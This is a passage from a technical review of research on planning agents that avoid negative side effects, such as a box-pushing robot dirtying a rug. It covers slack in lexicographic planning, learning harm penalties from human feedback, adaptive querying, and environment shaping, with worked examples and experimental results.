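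Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. In the worst case, an agent loses η at every step forever. The discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the total loss can't exceed the slack, whichever permitted actions the agent takes.

### Estimating the slack

Someone still has to choose the slack, δ. If it is too small, the agent cannot avoid harm, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent could avoid side effects altogether. The algorithm solves the task as usual and records the expected reward from the starting state. It then disables every action that could cause a side effect, solves the task again and returns the difference between the two expected rewards. If the agent can no longer complete the task, the algorithm returns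 infinity, and the user has to choose the slack. The user may also override an estimate that seems too high.

The algorithm requires a list of which actions cause side effects, so the agent can run it only after it has learned about them. It also disables an action that leaves a faint smudge just as it disables one that ruins the rug, because it finds how much task reward the agent must give up to cause no harm at all. Avoiding all harm may not be worth that much. In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent that gives up half of its best possible task reward causes no harm, while one that gives up a quarter causes harm with an expected penalty of 3. Many users would not give up another quarter of the task reward to remove that penalty, but the algorithm doesn't account for this trade-off.

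### Why the test can refuse a harmless detour

The estimate and the per-state test are inconsistent. Suppose the route over the rug takes 10 steps, the detour takes 13, each step costs one unit, and γ is 0.95. The discounted cost is (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 8.03 for the rug route and (1 − 0.95¹³)/0.05 ≈ 9.73 for the detour. The algorithm returns the difference between the unrounded costs, about 1.71, so η is 0.05 × 1.71 ≈ 0.085.

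If the routes split at the first step and the robot can't turn back, the first decision carries the whole loss of 1.71. That is twenty times what the test allows, so the planner removes the detour and the robot dirties the rug. Yet that loss is exactly δ, the amount the user agreed to.

Moving the fork elsewhere would not help. A 13-step route that lost the full 0.085 at every step would lose only 0.83 in total, about half of the slack. The formula reserves the other half for steps the robot will never take, because the task ends when the box arrives. A route that loses exactly δ in total must therefore fail the test at some step, as in any task that ends. In this example the test leaves the robot no freedom, since a single wasted step loses at least 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 when the goal is ten steps away.

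Raising the slack until the detour passes would also let the robot stand still forever. The detour needs η = 1.71, which makes the slack δ about 34. A robot that never delivered the box would lose at most 20 units, well within that slack, because one unit a step with γ = 0.95 adds up to 1/0.05.

Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee and write that "this strong bound can be relaxed, if desired", without saying by how much. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends the model to agents that cannot fully observe their state, again with strong bounds on slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeat the formula in their 2022 paper and prove that their algorithm finds the smallest sufficient slack. Their proof concerns the total loss from the starting state, and they don't discuss whether the resulting route would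 pass the per-state test.

Their experiments suggest that their software applied the slack more loosely. In their driving problem, moving slowly costs one unit more than moving fast, and a slow car doesn't splash. The estimated slack must be below 20, so η must be below 1, and under the strict test the car could never slow down for a puddle. Yet the agents in the experiments did splash less.

### Applying the slack to the whole route

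*Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) examined this weakness in the same year as the original model, and showed that a policy from the per-state test can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. This description of the result comes from *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022), which criticises the test for overconstraining the agent's actions.

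Both papers measure the slack once, from the starting state. The planner first finds the lowest expected task cost, then minimises the second cost over all policies whose expected task cost exceeds that minimum by at most δ. It can do this with a linear program like the Michigan group's, with one added constraint on the total task cost. Miura and colleagues don't discount later costs, so the rug route costs 10, the detour costs 13, and the estimated slack is 3. The limit is therefore 13, and the planner accepts the detour no matter where the two routes diverge.

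In this version, when the slack is too small for the detour, the best policy may be to choose a route at random. With a slack of 1.5 steps, the best policy takes the detour half the time and crosses the rug the other half, averaging 11.5 steps. Miura and colleagues give a similar example to show that policies with some randomness can be better than any fixed rule. Randomness makes sense for limiting something like fuel use, which adds up from trip to trip. It is less useful for a rug that stays dirty, because a robot that makes a delivery every day would probably spoil it within the first few days. A designer could insist on a policy without randomness, but Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem quickly.

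Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated racetrack, a search-and-rescue task and route planning for a hybrid car. They set η in the per-state test to the whole slack, because (1 − γ)δ would be zero without discounting. In the rescue task, small changes in η made the per-state method's results jump, while the whole-route method traded time for fuel more gradually. The racetrack results were closer. On one track the per-state method gave up no time to improve the other objectives, but the final values hardly differed.

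The whole-route method used to be slow because a plain linear program covers every state. The 2022 paper uses heuristic search, which examines only states that could matter to a good route. The tests used 5×5 rescue grids, some with almost 90 million states, with 30 random problems in each setting. The linear program solved none of them within an hour, while the search methods solved 17 to 28 per setting and usually examined a few thousand states. Miura and colleagues mention side effects as an application of lexicographic planning but did not test their method on the box-pushing or driving problems.

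### Experiments with more and less slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on 15×15 grids, with five maps for pushing a box and five for driving. Each step with the box took one unit of time, and pushing it over a delicate surface carried a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the surface. Each driving step took one unit at high speed and two at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

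For the maps on which harm was avoidable, they varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the algorithm's estimate. As the slack grew, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average task cost changed very little. They conclude that the estimates are reasonable. Avoiding harm added little to the task cost on these maps, where the estimated slack was typically within 15% of the expected task cost. The detour in the rug example, at 21% of the discounted cost, would be a larger increase than usual. A home with one narrow corridor and a rug along its whole length could require a much larger increase.

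When harm was unavoidable, the algorithm returned infinity, so the researchers had to choose a number themselves. They used 15% of the expected task cost, taken from the avoidable cases, and report no other values. They tested this only on box-pushing maps with no route over harmless floor, and not on driving, because a car can always slow down for a puddle. Most methods of learning the penalty worked about as well as on the other maps. But the paper acknowledges that a new policy may not reduce unavoidable harm by much, for example if a rug covers the entire floor.

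The choice of 15% is hard to justify when harm is unavoidable. The estimate is the delay needed to cause no harm in the avoidable cases, and no amount of delay achieves that when some harm is unavoidable. The user has to decide how much delay each reduction in harm is worth, which can't be determined from the delay needed to avoid harm on other maps.

### Should the task rank above harm?

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three main reasons for ranking the task above side effects. First, their method is for settings where the user cares more about the task. Second, the two objectives may have different units, such as minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug, and a ranking doesn't require converting one into the other. Third, a weighted sum would need careful tuning and might not limit the loss on the task. They add that separate rewards make the trade-off easier for users to understand,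 and that the agent can learn about side effects without corrupting the part of its model that already works.

A fixed limit on cost can rule out every plan, as when a user demands delivery within nine steps and the shortest route takes ten. A ranking with slack also avoids this problem. Slack is relative to the best achievable cost, so some plan always satisfies it if the task is possible. Miura and colleagues prove this for their whole-route version.

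The user still has to choose how much slack to allow. "Up to three extra steps" is easier to understand than a weight on an abstract penalty, but choosing it requires the same kind of judgement about how much a clean rug is worth. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that choosing the right slack can be hard because it requires a deep understanding of the trade-offs. They suggest that the algorithm could show the user several solutions with different amounts of slack.

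Measuring slack from the best route can also produce strange choices. Suppose a user allows three extra steps, so the robot takes a 13-step detour instead of the 10-step route over the rug. If opening a door then creates an 8-step route, also over the rug, the limit drops from 13 steps to 11. The detour now exceeds the limit, so the robot dirties the rug, even though neither the detour's length nor the user's feelings about the rug have changed.

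The more serious objection is that slack limits the loss on the task but not the harm. If the shortest harmless route is slightly longer than the slack permits, the robot takes a harmful one, however large the penalty for harm. This may be acceptable when the harm is a smudge on a rug, but it is plainly wrong when the harm is an injury, since no sensible user would let a robot hurt someone to save a fourth extra step.

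A strict ranking without slack is even harder to defend because it violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Let A be a 10-step delivery that leaves the rug clean, B a 10-step delivery that dirties it, and C an 11-step delivery that leaves it clean. Someone who ranks time strictly first prefers A to B and B to C. But any gamble that includes C has an average time above ten steps, so this person would rather dirty the rug for certain than accept a one-in-a-million chance of a one-step delay. Such preferences are possible, but few people would make this trade-off. Building on earlier work that drops the axiom, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which a single reward function cannot represent someone's preferences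 in an MDP. Slack removes the problem for small delays, but it returns once the slack is used up.

Saisubramanian and colleagues accept the objection about serious harm. They restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They write that the ordering may have to change for safety-critical ones, because people would expect the agent to put safety before performance. Wray and colleagues had used safety first and cost second as an example of a natural lexicographic ordering.

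Ranking every side effect above the task would cause the opposite problem, since a robot might take a very long detour to avoid a trivial smudge. The model allows any number of ranked objectives, so a designer could rank preventing severe harm above the task and preventing mild harm below it. The 2022 experiments instead combined mild and severe effects in one penalty, and avoiding splashes to pedestrians, the severe case in the driving problem, ranked below travel time.

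### Priorities that depend on the context

The right ordering may also depend on where the agent is or who is with it. Wray and colleagues allowed for this in 2015 by dividing the states into groups, each with its own ordering. In their example, the car minimises travel time while the driver is alert, but it may add up to ten seconds to the trip to reach roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, reducing manual driving comes first. On a map of part of Boston, the planner chose a more direct route for the alert driver and a longer one, on roads suitable for self-driving, for the tired driver.

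Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, applied the idea to harm that matters more in some places than others. One of their simulated robots collects chemical samples underwater. It should deliver the samples, avoid damaging coral and save its battery by keeping out of eddies. In open water, delivery comes first and coral second. When the robot is near coral and carrying a sample, avoiding damage comes first. In an eddy, the battery comes first. If a state belongs to more than one of these contexts, a separate ranking of the contexts decides which ordering applies. For this robot, coral outranks open water, which outranks eddies.

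Rustagi and colleagues criticise the 2015 model for offering no principled way to divide the states into groups and no way to resolve contradictions between the groups. Suppose the fastest route to the drop-off point crosses a reef. The open-water policy sends the robot towards the reef, and the coral policy turns it back into open water once it gets close. The robot keeps going back and forth, even though each policy is sensible by its own ordering.

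Their planner computes one policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then combines the policies, using each only in its own context's states. It searches the result for conflicts, or states from which the robot cannot reach its goal. If it finds any, it keeps the policies of the higher-ranked contexts fixed and replans the lower-ranked ones, moving up the ranking until the conflicts disappear. At the reef, it would keep the coral policy and change the open-water one so that the robot goes around.

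The planner was tested on the underwater robot, a warehouse robot that should avoid slippery tiles and workers' corridors, and a self-driving taxi that should avoid potholes. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Wray and colleagues, adapted to contexts | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Combined policies, conflicts left in | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
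| Combined policies, conflicts removed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, with contexts learned from ten expert demonstrations | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

Rustagi and colleagues assume that a conflict-free policy exists and prove that their method finds one, so its perfect scores are not very surprising. The main evidence for resolving conflicts is how badly the other methods do without it. In the warehouse test, a real wheeled robot could not reach its goal when conflicts were left unresolved. The low taxi score shows how much the method depends on a correct map of the contexts. If contexts are assigned wrongly, a conflict-free policy can still often fail, because being conflict-free requires only some chance of reaching the goal.

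Putting coral first near the reef partly answers the objection to ranking the task above harm. However, the 2025 definition has no slack, so the objectives are strictly ordered in each context. Near coral, the robot would delay as long as necessary to prevent the slightest damage, provided it could still reach its goal, and in open water it would not delay at all to protect coral. People also have to decide where one context ends and another begins. Rustagi and colleagues note that these decisions often rest on experts' subjective judgement and have significant ethical implications.

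## How does an agent learn a side-effect penalty from people?

A planner can rank avoiding side effects below completing the task only if it has a penalty for them, and the agent usually has to learn that penalty after deployment. Saisubramanian and colleagues divide the learning into three steps. The agent first collects examples of actions and their penalties. It then trains a model on these examples to predict the penalties of other actions. Finally, it plans its task again, with the predicted penalties as the second objective.

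The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on different samples of the data. The model uses only a few features of the agent's state. For the box-pushing robot, these are whether it is pushing the box and the type of surface it is on. For the car, they are its speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby.

### What the agent can learn from each kind of feedback

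The agent learns the actual size of a penalty from random queries and exploration. With the other kinds of feedback, it records a penalty of 0 for an acceptable action and a fixed 10, the largest penalty in the test problems, for an unacceptable one.

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent picks actions at random and the user gives the exact penalty for each | Few people could put an accurate number on a smudge |
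| Strict approval | The user rejects every harmful action that the agent asks about | Mild harm counts as much as severe harm |
| Lenient approval | The user rejects only severely harmful actions | Mild harm looks harmless |
| Corrections | The user watches the agent, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | The user performs the task, and the agent marks its own action as harmful wherever the two differ | The agent learns nothing about places the user avoids |
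| Exploration | The agent tries actions and receives a penalty signal | The agent causes the harm it is learning about |

A fixed penalty is misleading when the agent has to choose between harms. Suppose the only two routes to the goal cross three squares with a mild penalty of 5 each and two squares with a severe penalty of 10 each. The true totals are 15 and 20, so the first route is better. After strict approval, the robot counts every square as 10, calculates totals of 30 and 20, and takes the second route. After lenient approval, it counts the mild squares as 0, calculates totals of 0 and 20, and takes the first. But if somebody then cleared a slightly longer, harmless path, the robot would still take the first route, because it assigns no penalty to the mild squares.

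A correction gives the robot more information than a rejection because the user also names an acceptable action, or the least harmful one if every action does some harm. The robot then treats all other actions in that state as unacceptable. If the user stops it at the edge of the rug and sends it left, the robot records a penalty of 10 for going right, even if the floor there is bare. It also treats silence as approval, so it records a penalty of 0 for any harm the user overlooks.

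An exploring agent follows its usual policy but takes a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A real robot would have to dirty rugs to learn the penalty for doing so, so the researchers had the agent explore in a simulator. But a designer must already know about a side effect to program its penalty into the simulator, so exploration is of little use for harms that nobody foresaw.

### Which feedback worked

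Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these signals with simulated human feedback on the box-pushing and driving maps they used to test slack. The agent could use up to 7,000 items of feedback, or 100 episodes of exploration. They averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Random queries and strict approval also reduced harm considerably with 500 examples. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 40 minutes to give 500 answers and almost ten hours to give 7,000. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Strict approval also did worse on maps where some harm was unavoidable, because it doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

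Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more of them did not always reduce the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that a demonstration contains few examples of harmful actions and none from states the user didn't visit. They add that the user's route may take longer than the slack permits, in which case the agent can't follow it.

The choice of features probably made this worse in the box-pushing problem. A user who walks around the rug visits only bare floor. Wherever the user's move differs from the robot's, the robot records a penalty of 10 and stores it with the features "pushing the box" and "bare floor". A forest trained on this data could learn that bare floor is harmful, and it would have no data about rugs. This would also explain why demonstrations did about as well as the other signals on the maps with unavoidable harm, where every demonstration has to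 cross a delicate surface.

The kind of feedback also determined which parts of the map the agent learned about. Random queries and approval requests covered most of the map. In the other kinds of feedback, each state follows from the one before, so the examples cluster along a few routes. This sampling bias was strongest for exploration, which covered the smallest area whichever probability the agent used. Exploration still worked well because it covered the area around the agent's usual route, where the agent most needed to know about harm. It might work less well if the only harmless route were far from the usual one.

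The learning problem in these tests was also very small. There are three types of surface and the robot is either pushing the box or not, so there are only six combinations of features to learn, and eight for the car. A few hundred accurate answers should be plenty, and the results are a poor guide to how many a household robot would need if it described its surroundings with hundreds of features.

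### What happens when the state omits the rug

To test how much learning depends on the agent's features, the researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's features, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. They also removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's features, leaving only its speed. The agents then had trouble learning to avoid harm, whatever kind of feedback they received.

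Without the surface type, the robot receives conflicting penalties for what looks like the same action, and the forest averages them. Suppose half of its examples come from bare floor (penalty 0), a quarter from mildly delicate surfaces (5) and a quarter from very delicate ones (10). The average penalty for pushing the box is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.75 per move, wherever the robot is. An 8-move route over the rug has a predicted penalty of 30 and a 12-move detour around it has one of 45, so the learned penalty also favors crossing the rug.

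The car makes a different mistake. It learns an average penalty for driving fast, so slowing down on a dry road reduces its expected penalty as much as slowing down in a puddle. It may use up its slack by slowing down on dry roads, then drive fast through a puddle and splash a pedestrian. More feedback wouldn't help in either case, because it would only make the average more precise.

### Harm that depends on a whole trip

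Some harms depend on a sequence of actions, and a penalty attached to single actions can't represent them. Suppose a passenger doesn't mind if the car speeds through one puddle but does mind if it speeds through three. If every puddle has the same penalty, that penalty must be 0 because one puddle is acceptable, but then the total for three puddles is also 0. The designer could add a count of puddles to the car's state, but a count from 0 to 20 would multiply the number of states by 21.

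In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) instead keep a compressed record of the trip using a finite state controller, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal nodes.

1. A labelling function turns each step of the trip into a few true-or-false statements, such as whether the car is going fast and whether it is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby.
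2. The controller moves to another node, with a probability that depends on its current node and on those statements.
3. At the end of the trip, the controller outputs a category, which is no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

The agent learns these probabilities from complete trips that someone has sorted into the three categories. The data don't show which nodes the controller should pass through, so the researchers use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with hidden parts. It alternates between estimating the hidden nodes and adjusting the probabilities to make the known categories more likely.

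The agent then plans with a linear program similar to the Michigan group's, except that each variable is the expected number of times the agent takes an action in a given state while the controller is at a given node. The program maximises the task reward while keeping the frequency of each category of harm within a threshold and the loss of task reward over the whole route within the slack. Since the program discounts later events, a threshold above zero permits harm more often on longer trips. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, a threshold of 10 percent would permit harm on about 13 percent of 30-step trips.

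In the box-pushing test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug was mild harm and dirtying more was severe. In the driving test, speeding through puddles for more than a quarter of the route was mild harm, and doing so near pedestrians was severe. After training on 75 trips, an eight-node controller classified 91 percent of new box-pushing trips correctly. A seven-node controller reached 89 percent in the driving test after training on 300 trips. Four-node controllers were right only about 67 percent of the time in both tests. A controller of fixed size cannot calculate exact percentages for routes of every length, which may be why accuracy levelled off near 90 percent.

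The agent's original policy caused severe harm in 95 percent of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. With both thresholds set to zero, the new planner caused no harm in 10,000 simulated runs of each task when it found a plan. In box pushing, it found a plan when the slack was 20 percent of the task value, but not at 15 percent. Unlike a ranking with slack, this program can leave the agent without a plan, because it treats the limit on harm as a strict requirement.

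Srivastava and colleagues also tested the older lexicographic method, which caused harm in nearly every run. This comparison doesn't show how much the controller contributed, because the older method did just as badly when the harm came from single actions. Even with a perfect model of the penalties, it dirtied the rug in about 97 percent of runs. They attribute this to the way it divides the slack between individual steps, which their own method avoids. Some or most of the improvement could therefore come from applying the slack to the whole route. The driving test is also a weak test of sequences, because most of the harm in it was severe, and the car can avoid severe harm by slowing down at each puddle with a pedestrian nearby.

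The method does not solve the problem of missing features either. The designer supplies the labelling function, so someone must have thought of puddles and pedestrians in advance.

### Choosing where to ask and in what form

Corrections give the agent more information than approvals but take more time and effort to provide. An agent could therefore ask for corrections in a few important states and for approvals elsewhere. Anand and Saisubramanian presented this idea in a 2024 workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They developed it in their paper on adaptive querying, posted in December 2024, and a journal version with a robot experiment followed in February 2026.

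The agent first groups states with similar features, for example all the squares of grass with puddles. It asks about a few states from each group, compares the answers with what its model had predicted, and takes more of its next questions from the groups where the model was most wrong. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

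D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) log(p(l) / q(l))

The sum is over the severity levels l (none, mild and severe). In the 2026 version, p(l) is the share of actions in a state that have severity l according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share the model had predicted.

Anand and Saisubramanian describe a state with four actions. The model predicts that all four are harmless, so its shares are 1, 0 and 0. The user then rejects one action, which changes the shares in the data to 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The divergence is now infinite because the model gave severe harm a share of zero. A program using the formula must therefore replace zeros with small numbers. The large divergence correctly shows that the agent should ask more about states like this one.

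However, the shares don't record which action was harmful. If the user rejects only "left" and the model had predicted that only "right" was harmful, both sets of shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The divergence is zero, so the agent has no reason to ask again about a state where it would choose the wrong action. The formula in the 2024 version avoids this flaw by comparing the actions one by one.

The agent also scores each form of feedback f and asks in the form with the highest score. In the 2024 version by Anand and Saisubramanian, the score is

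ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the user will answer in that form, and C(f) is the effort that answering takes. V(f) is the divergence that remains between the feedback and the model after training. The second term favours forms that the agent has rarely received, where t is the number of rounds so far, n(f) is the number of answers in that form, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

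With this formula, the agent prefers forms of feedback that its model already fits well, as long as they take little effort and the user is likely to answer. This differs slightly from Anand and Saisubramanian's description, which is that the agent chooses the most informative form. V(f), the divergence between the model and the feedback, is in the denominator, so a divergence of 0.1 makes the first term five times as large as a divergence of 0.5 does, all else being equal.

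The simulated tests included a city with grass and puddles, a room with vases, and a robot that could wrap a box before pushing it. For an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, Anand and Saisubramanian used recordings of real players' moves and eye movements, and treated an action as acceptable if its outcome matched where the player was looking. Adaptive querying caused as little harm as the alternatives, or less, such as always using the kind of query that took the user the least effort, always using the kind the user was most likely to answer, and asking about random states.

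The tests with fixed pairs of formats support adapting the format, because the better order varied in a way a designer would struggle to predict. When the robot pushed a box, demonstrations followed by corrections reduced harm with fewer queries than the reverse order. In the room with vases, demonstrations were more useful after corrections. But corrections alone also did well in all the tests that compared single formats, so the main benefit of adapting may be to spare the user some effort.

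The learned penalty also raised the cost of the task. These agents add the penalty to the task cost with equal weight instead of ranking the task first, so no slack limits how much longer the task can take. In the simulated city, the average trip cost was 36 units without learning and 49 with adaptive querying, an increase of more than a third. Most of the increase was probably needed to avoid harm on that map, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the penalties averaged 51.

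Adaptive querying gives the agent an explicit rule for when to ask. Examples of bad behaviour may not be enough to teach an agent to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training small language models that operate software tools, using negative examples to discourage changes the user hasn't requested. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was unclear.

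### An experiment with thirty people and a robot arm

For the 2026 version, Anand and Saisubramanian recruited 30 people aged 18 to 72 to teach a robot arm. The arm had to put a plush toy and a rigid box into two bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object counted as severe harm with the box and mild harm with the toy. Hitting a sturdy object with the box also counted as mild harm. Participants answered on a screen or moved the arm by hand. Each taught the robot in four ways, in varying order, and then watched it perform the task.

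| Method | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, 1 to 7 | Perceived competence, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive querying | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Earlier method that estimates how reliably the person uses each format | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive choice of format, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

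Adaptive querying differs greatly from its two reduced versions, which is good evidence that choosing both the state and the format helps. Its advantage over the earlier method is much less certain. The difference in penalty is 1.17, slightly less than one standard error, and Anand and Saisubramanian report no significance test for it. They conclude that adaptive querying reduces the user's workload, but the only significant pairwise difference in workload was between the version with random states and the earlier method.

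Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the robot's questions matched their own judgement. The average was 3.14 for the choice of states and 3.79 for the choice of formats. Anand and Saisubramanian take these ratings as a sign that people found the questions relevant, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4.

### Do people notice the harm and report it consistently?

All of these methods assume that people recognise harm when they see it. The robot-arm study doesn't test this, because the researchers decided beforehand which collisions were harmful and showed participants examples of safe and harmful movements. In the simulated tests of adaptive querying, the user was a program that chose only among safe actions. A real owner may not see the robot cross the rug, or may find a scratch a week later and not know what caused it.

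The methods respond differently when users miss harms. Suppose a user notices severe harm only 30 percent of the time and otherwise approves the action. The 2022 forest averages the labels and predicts a penalty of about 3 instead of 10. An agent that ranks its task first would still avoid the harm if its slack allowed, because any penalty above 0 is worth avoiding. Adaptive querying uses a classifier, which predicts the most likely category. With seven "harmless" labels out of ten, it would predict no harm, and the robot would cross the rug.

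Uneven attention is a problem for both. A user who notices dirt nine times in ten on a pale rug but twice in ten on a dark one would teach the 2022 agent penalties of about 9 and 2. If the robot had to cross one of the rugs, it would always choose the dark one, although the dirt is the same. Disagreement between people can also distort the penalty. If one member of a household always rejects a harmful action and another always approves it, the average penalty is 5, so the robot treats the action as mildly harmful, which is neither person's opinion. The formal definition of the penalty includes each user's tolerance, but the learning procedure fits only one penalty function.

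Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people are slow to respond and may give inaccurate feedback. They leave robustness to such errors for future work, as Srivastava and colleagues do with robustness to noisy training data. Anand and Saisubramanian still assume in 2026 that feedback is immediate and accurate, and they describe detecting and correcting biased feedback as an open challenge.

Methods developed elsewhere for handling poor feedback may not work for side effects. *M3HF* (2025) presents a method for training several agents with human feedback of mixed quality. It combines the original task reward with rewards based on people's feedback, and gives a piece of feedback less weight if performance then falls or stops improving. This rule makes sense when the feedback is meant to improve performance, but accurate feedback about side effects can reduce it. For example, a robot that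 takes a detour because its owner complained about the rug will deliver the box later. If performance were measured by delivery time, the rule would give that accurate complaint less weight.

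## What can people do when the agent cannot learn to avoid the harm?

A robot cannot learn from feedback to avoid rugs if its state doesn't record them, and it cannot go around a rug that covers the whole floor. In both cases, the owner can roll up the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein developed this remedy, environment shaping, in 2021, and Saisubramanian and colleagues extended it in 2022. The robot still plans only for its task, and nobody has to update its model.

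Companies already change buildings to suit their robots. Amazon, for example, covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare and turned air-conditioning units to blow sideways. Those changes helped the robots do their jobs, whereas environment shaping protects things that the robot's task doesn't account for.

### How the user picks a change

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call the robot the "actor" and the person who rearranges the room the "designer". The designer is usually the robot's user, not the engineer who built it. The two share a map of the environment, but the user doesn't see the robot's model and the robot has no information about side effects. The user also has a list of possible changes, none of which may alter where the robot starts or its goal.

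1. The robot plans its task and gives the user some sample trajectories, because a complete policy can be too large to share.
2. The user works out the robot's policy from these samples and estimates the harm. If the harm is within the user's tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the user picks the untried change whose benefit most exceeds its cost. If no change is worth its cost, the process ends.
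4. The robot plans again with that change in place. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, the user discards the change. If it can, it provides new trajectories and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the user keeps the arrangement with the least estimated harm. The utility of a change ω in step 3 is

U(ω) = R(π, E) − R(π, E′) − C(ω)

Here π is the robot's current policy, E is the current environment, E′ is the environment after the change, R is the penalty for side effects, and C is the cost of the change. R and C must be in the same units. The user may spread the cost over all the times the robot will repeat its task.

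For example, suppose a rug covers 12 squares and the robot pushes its box over 4 of them, with a penalty of 5 for each. As in the 2022 experiments, removing the rug costs 0.4 per square and covering it with a protective sheet costs 0.2. Suppose also that moving the rug elsewhere in the room costs 1.

| Change | Harm on the current route | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the rug | 0 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
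| Cover the rug | 0 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| Move the rug | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The user therefore moves the rug. The penalty R applies to a whole policy rather than to single actions, so shaping, unlike the group's feedback method, can also deal with harm that builds up over a trip.

The formula assumes that the robot will keep its current route after the change. If the robot switches to a worse route, the user finds out in the next round and loses only some time. It is harder to catch the formula rejecting a change that would have helped. For example, opening a door might give the robot a shorter route that avoids the rug. Because the harm on the old route stays the same, the formula gives opening the door a negative utility, and the user never tries it.

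### Admissible, proper and robust changes

Saisubramanian and colleagues define three standards for shaping.

- Shaping is admissible if the robot can still complete its task within its slack and the harm is no greater than it was originally.
- Shaping is proper if it is admissible and also brings the harm within the user's tolerance.
- Shaping is robust if the harm stays within the user's tolerance under every policy that the slack allows.

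Moving the rug off the robot's route is admissible, and it is proper if the robot then causes no harm. It isn't robust if the rug now lies on a slightly longer route that the slack also allows. Removing or covering the rug is robust, because the box can't touch it on any route. In the example, moving the rug has the highest utility of the three changes, but it is the only one that may not be robust. The formula uses only the robot's current policy, so protection against other routes doesn't increase a change's utility.

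A change is policy-preserving if the robot's policy stays the same after it. This is certain when the change alters no feature that affects the policy, and the robot can then complete its task with no slack. All three changes to the rug qualify if the robot's state doesn't record rugs. But if the robot's model includes its wheels turning slowly on carpet, removing the rug could open up a faster route, perhaps past a vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell in advance whether a change is policy-preserving, since that depends on the robot's model.

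They prove that their algorithm always gives admissible shaping, but it may not give proper shaping, because every change on the list may leave too much harm or cost more than the harm it prevents.

However, the proof depends on an accurate estimate of the harm, and a few trajectories may not be enough to produce one. Suppose the box touches the rug only if the robot slips at one particular step, and it slips there one time in ten. The chance that none of five sample trajectories includes the slip is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The user could then accept an arrangement worse than the original. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the user can recover the whole policy only if the samples cover every state the robot can reach.

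### How well shaping worked in simulation

The box-pushing test used a 15×15 grid on which one move in ten slid to the right. Pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. The simulated user could choose from 24 changes, including moving the vase to a corner and blocking access to the area with the rug and vase. The robot had no slack, and the user tolerated no harm. After observing at most five trajectories, the user could choose a change that prevented the harm and preserved the robot's policy.

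The robot must plan again to evaluate each change, so the researchers also tried evaluating only three. The algorithm chooses the three by comparing the maps that different changes would produce. When two maps are very similar, it drops the more expensive change. The smaller list prevented harm about as well as the full one and halved the number of evaluations in most cases.

| Trajectories observed | Changes evaluated, full list | Changes evaluated, budget of three |
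|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 or 100 | 6 | 3 |

Even without a budget, the user never evaluated more than a quarter of the 24 changes, because those with the highest utility came first. The budget therefore saved at most three rounds of planning in this test.

Learning from feedback failed in the same test, but it had little chance of success because the robot's state omitted the rug. With no slack, the robot also ignored any feedback that would have lengthened its route. The comparison shows that shaping can work where learning can't, but it provides little evidence about which is better when the robot has suitable features and some slack.

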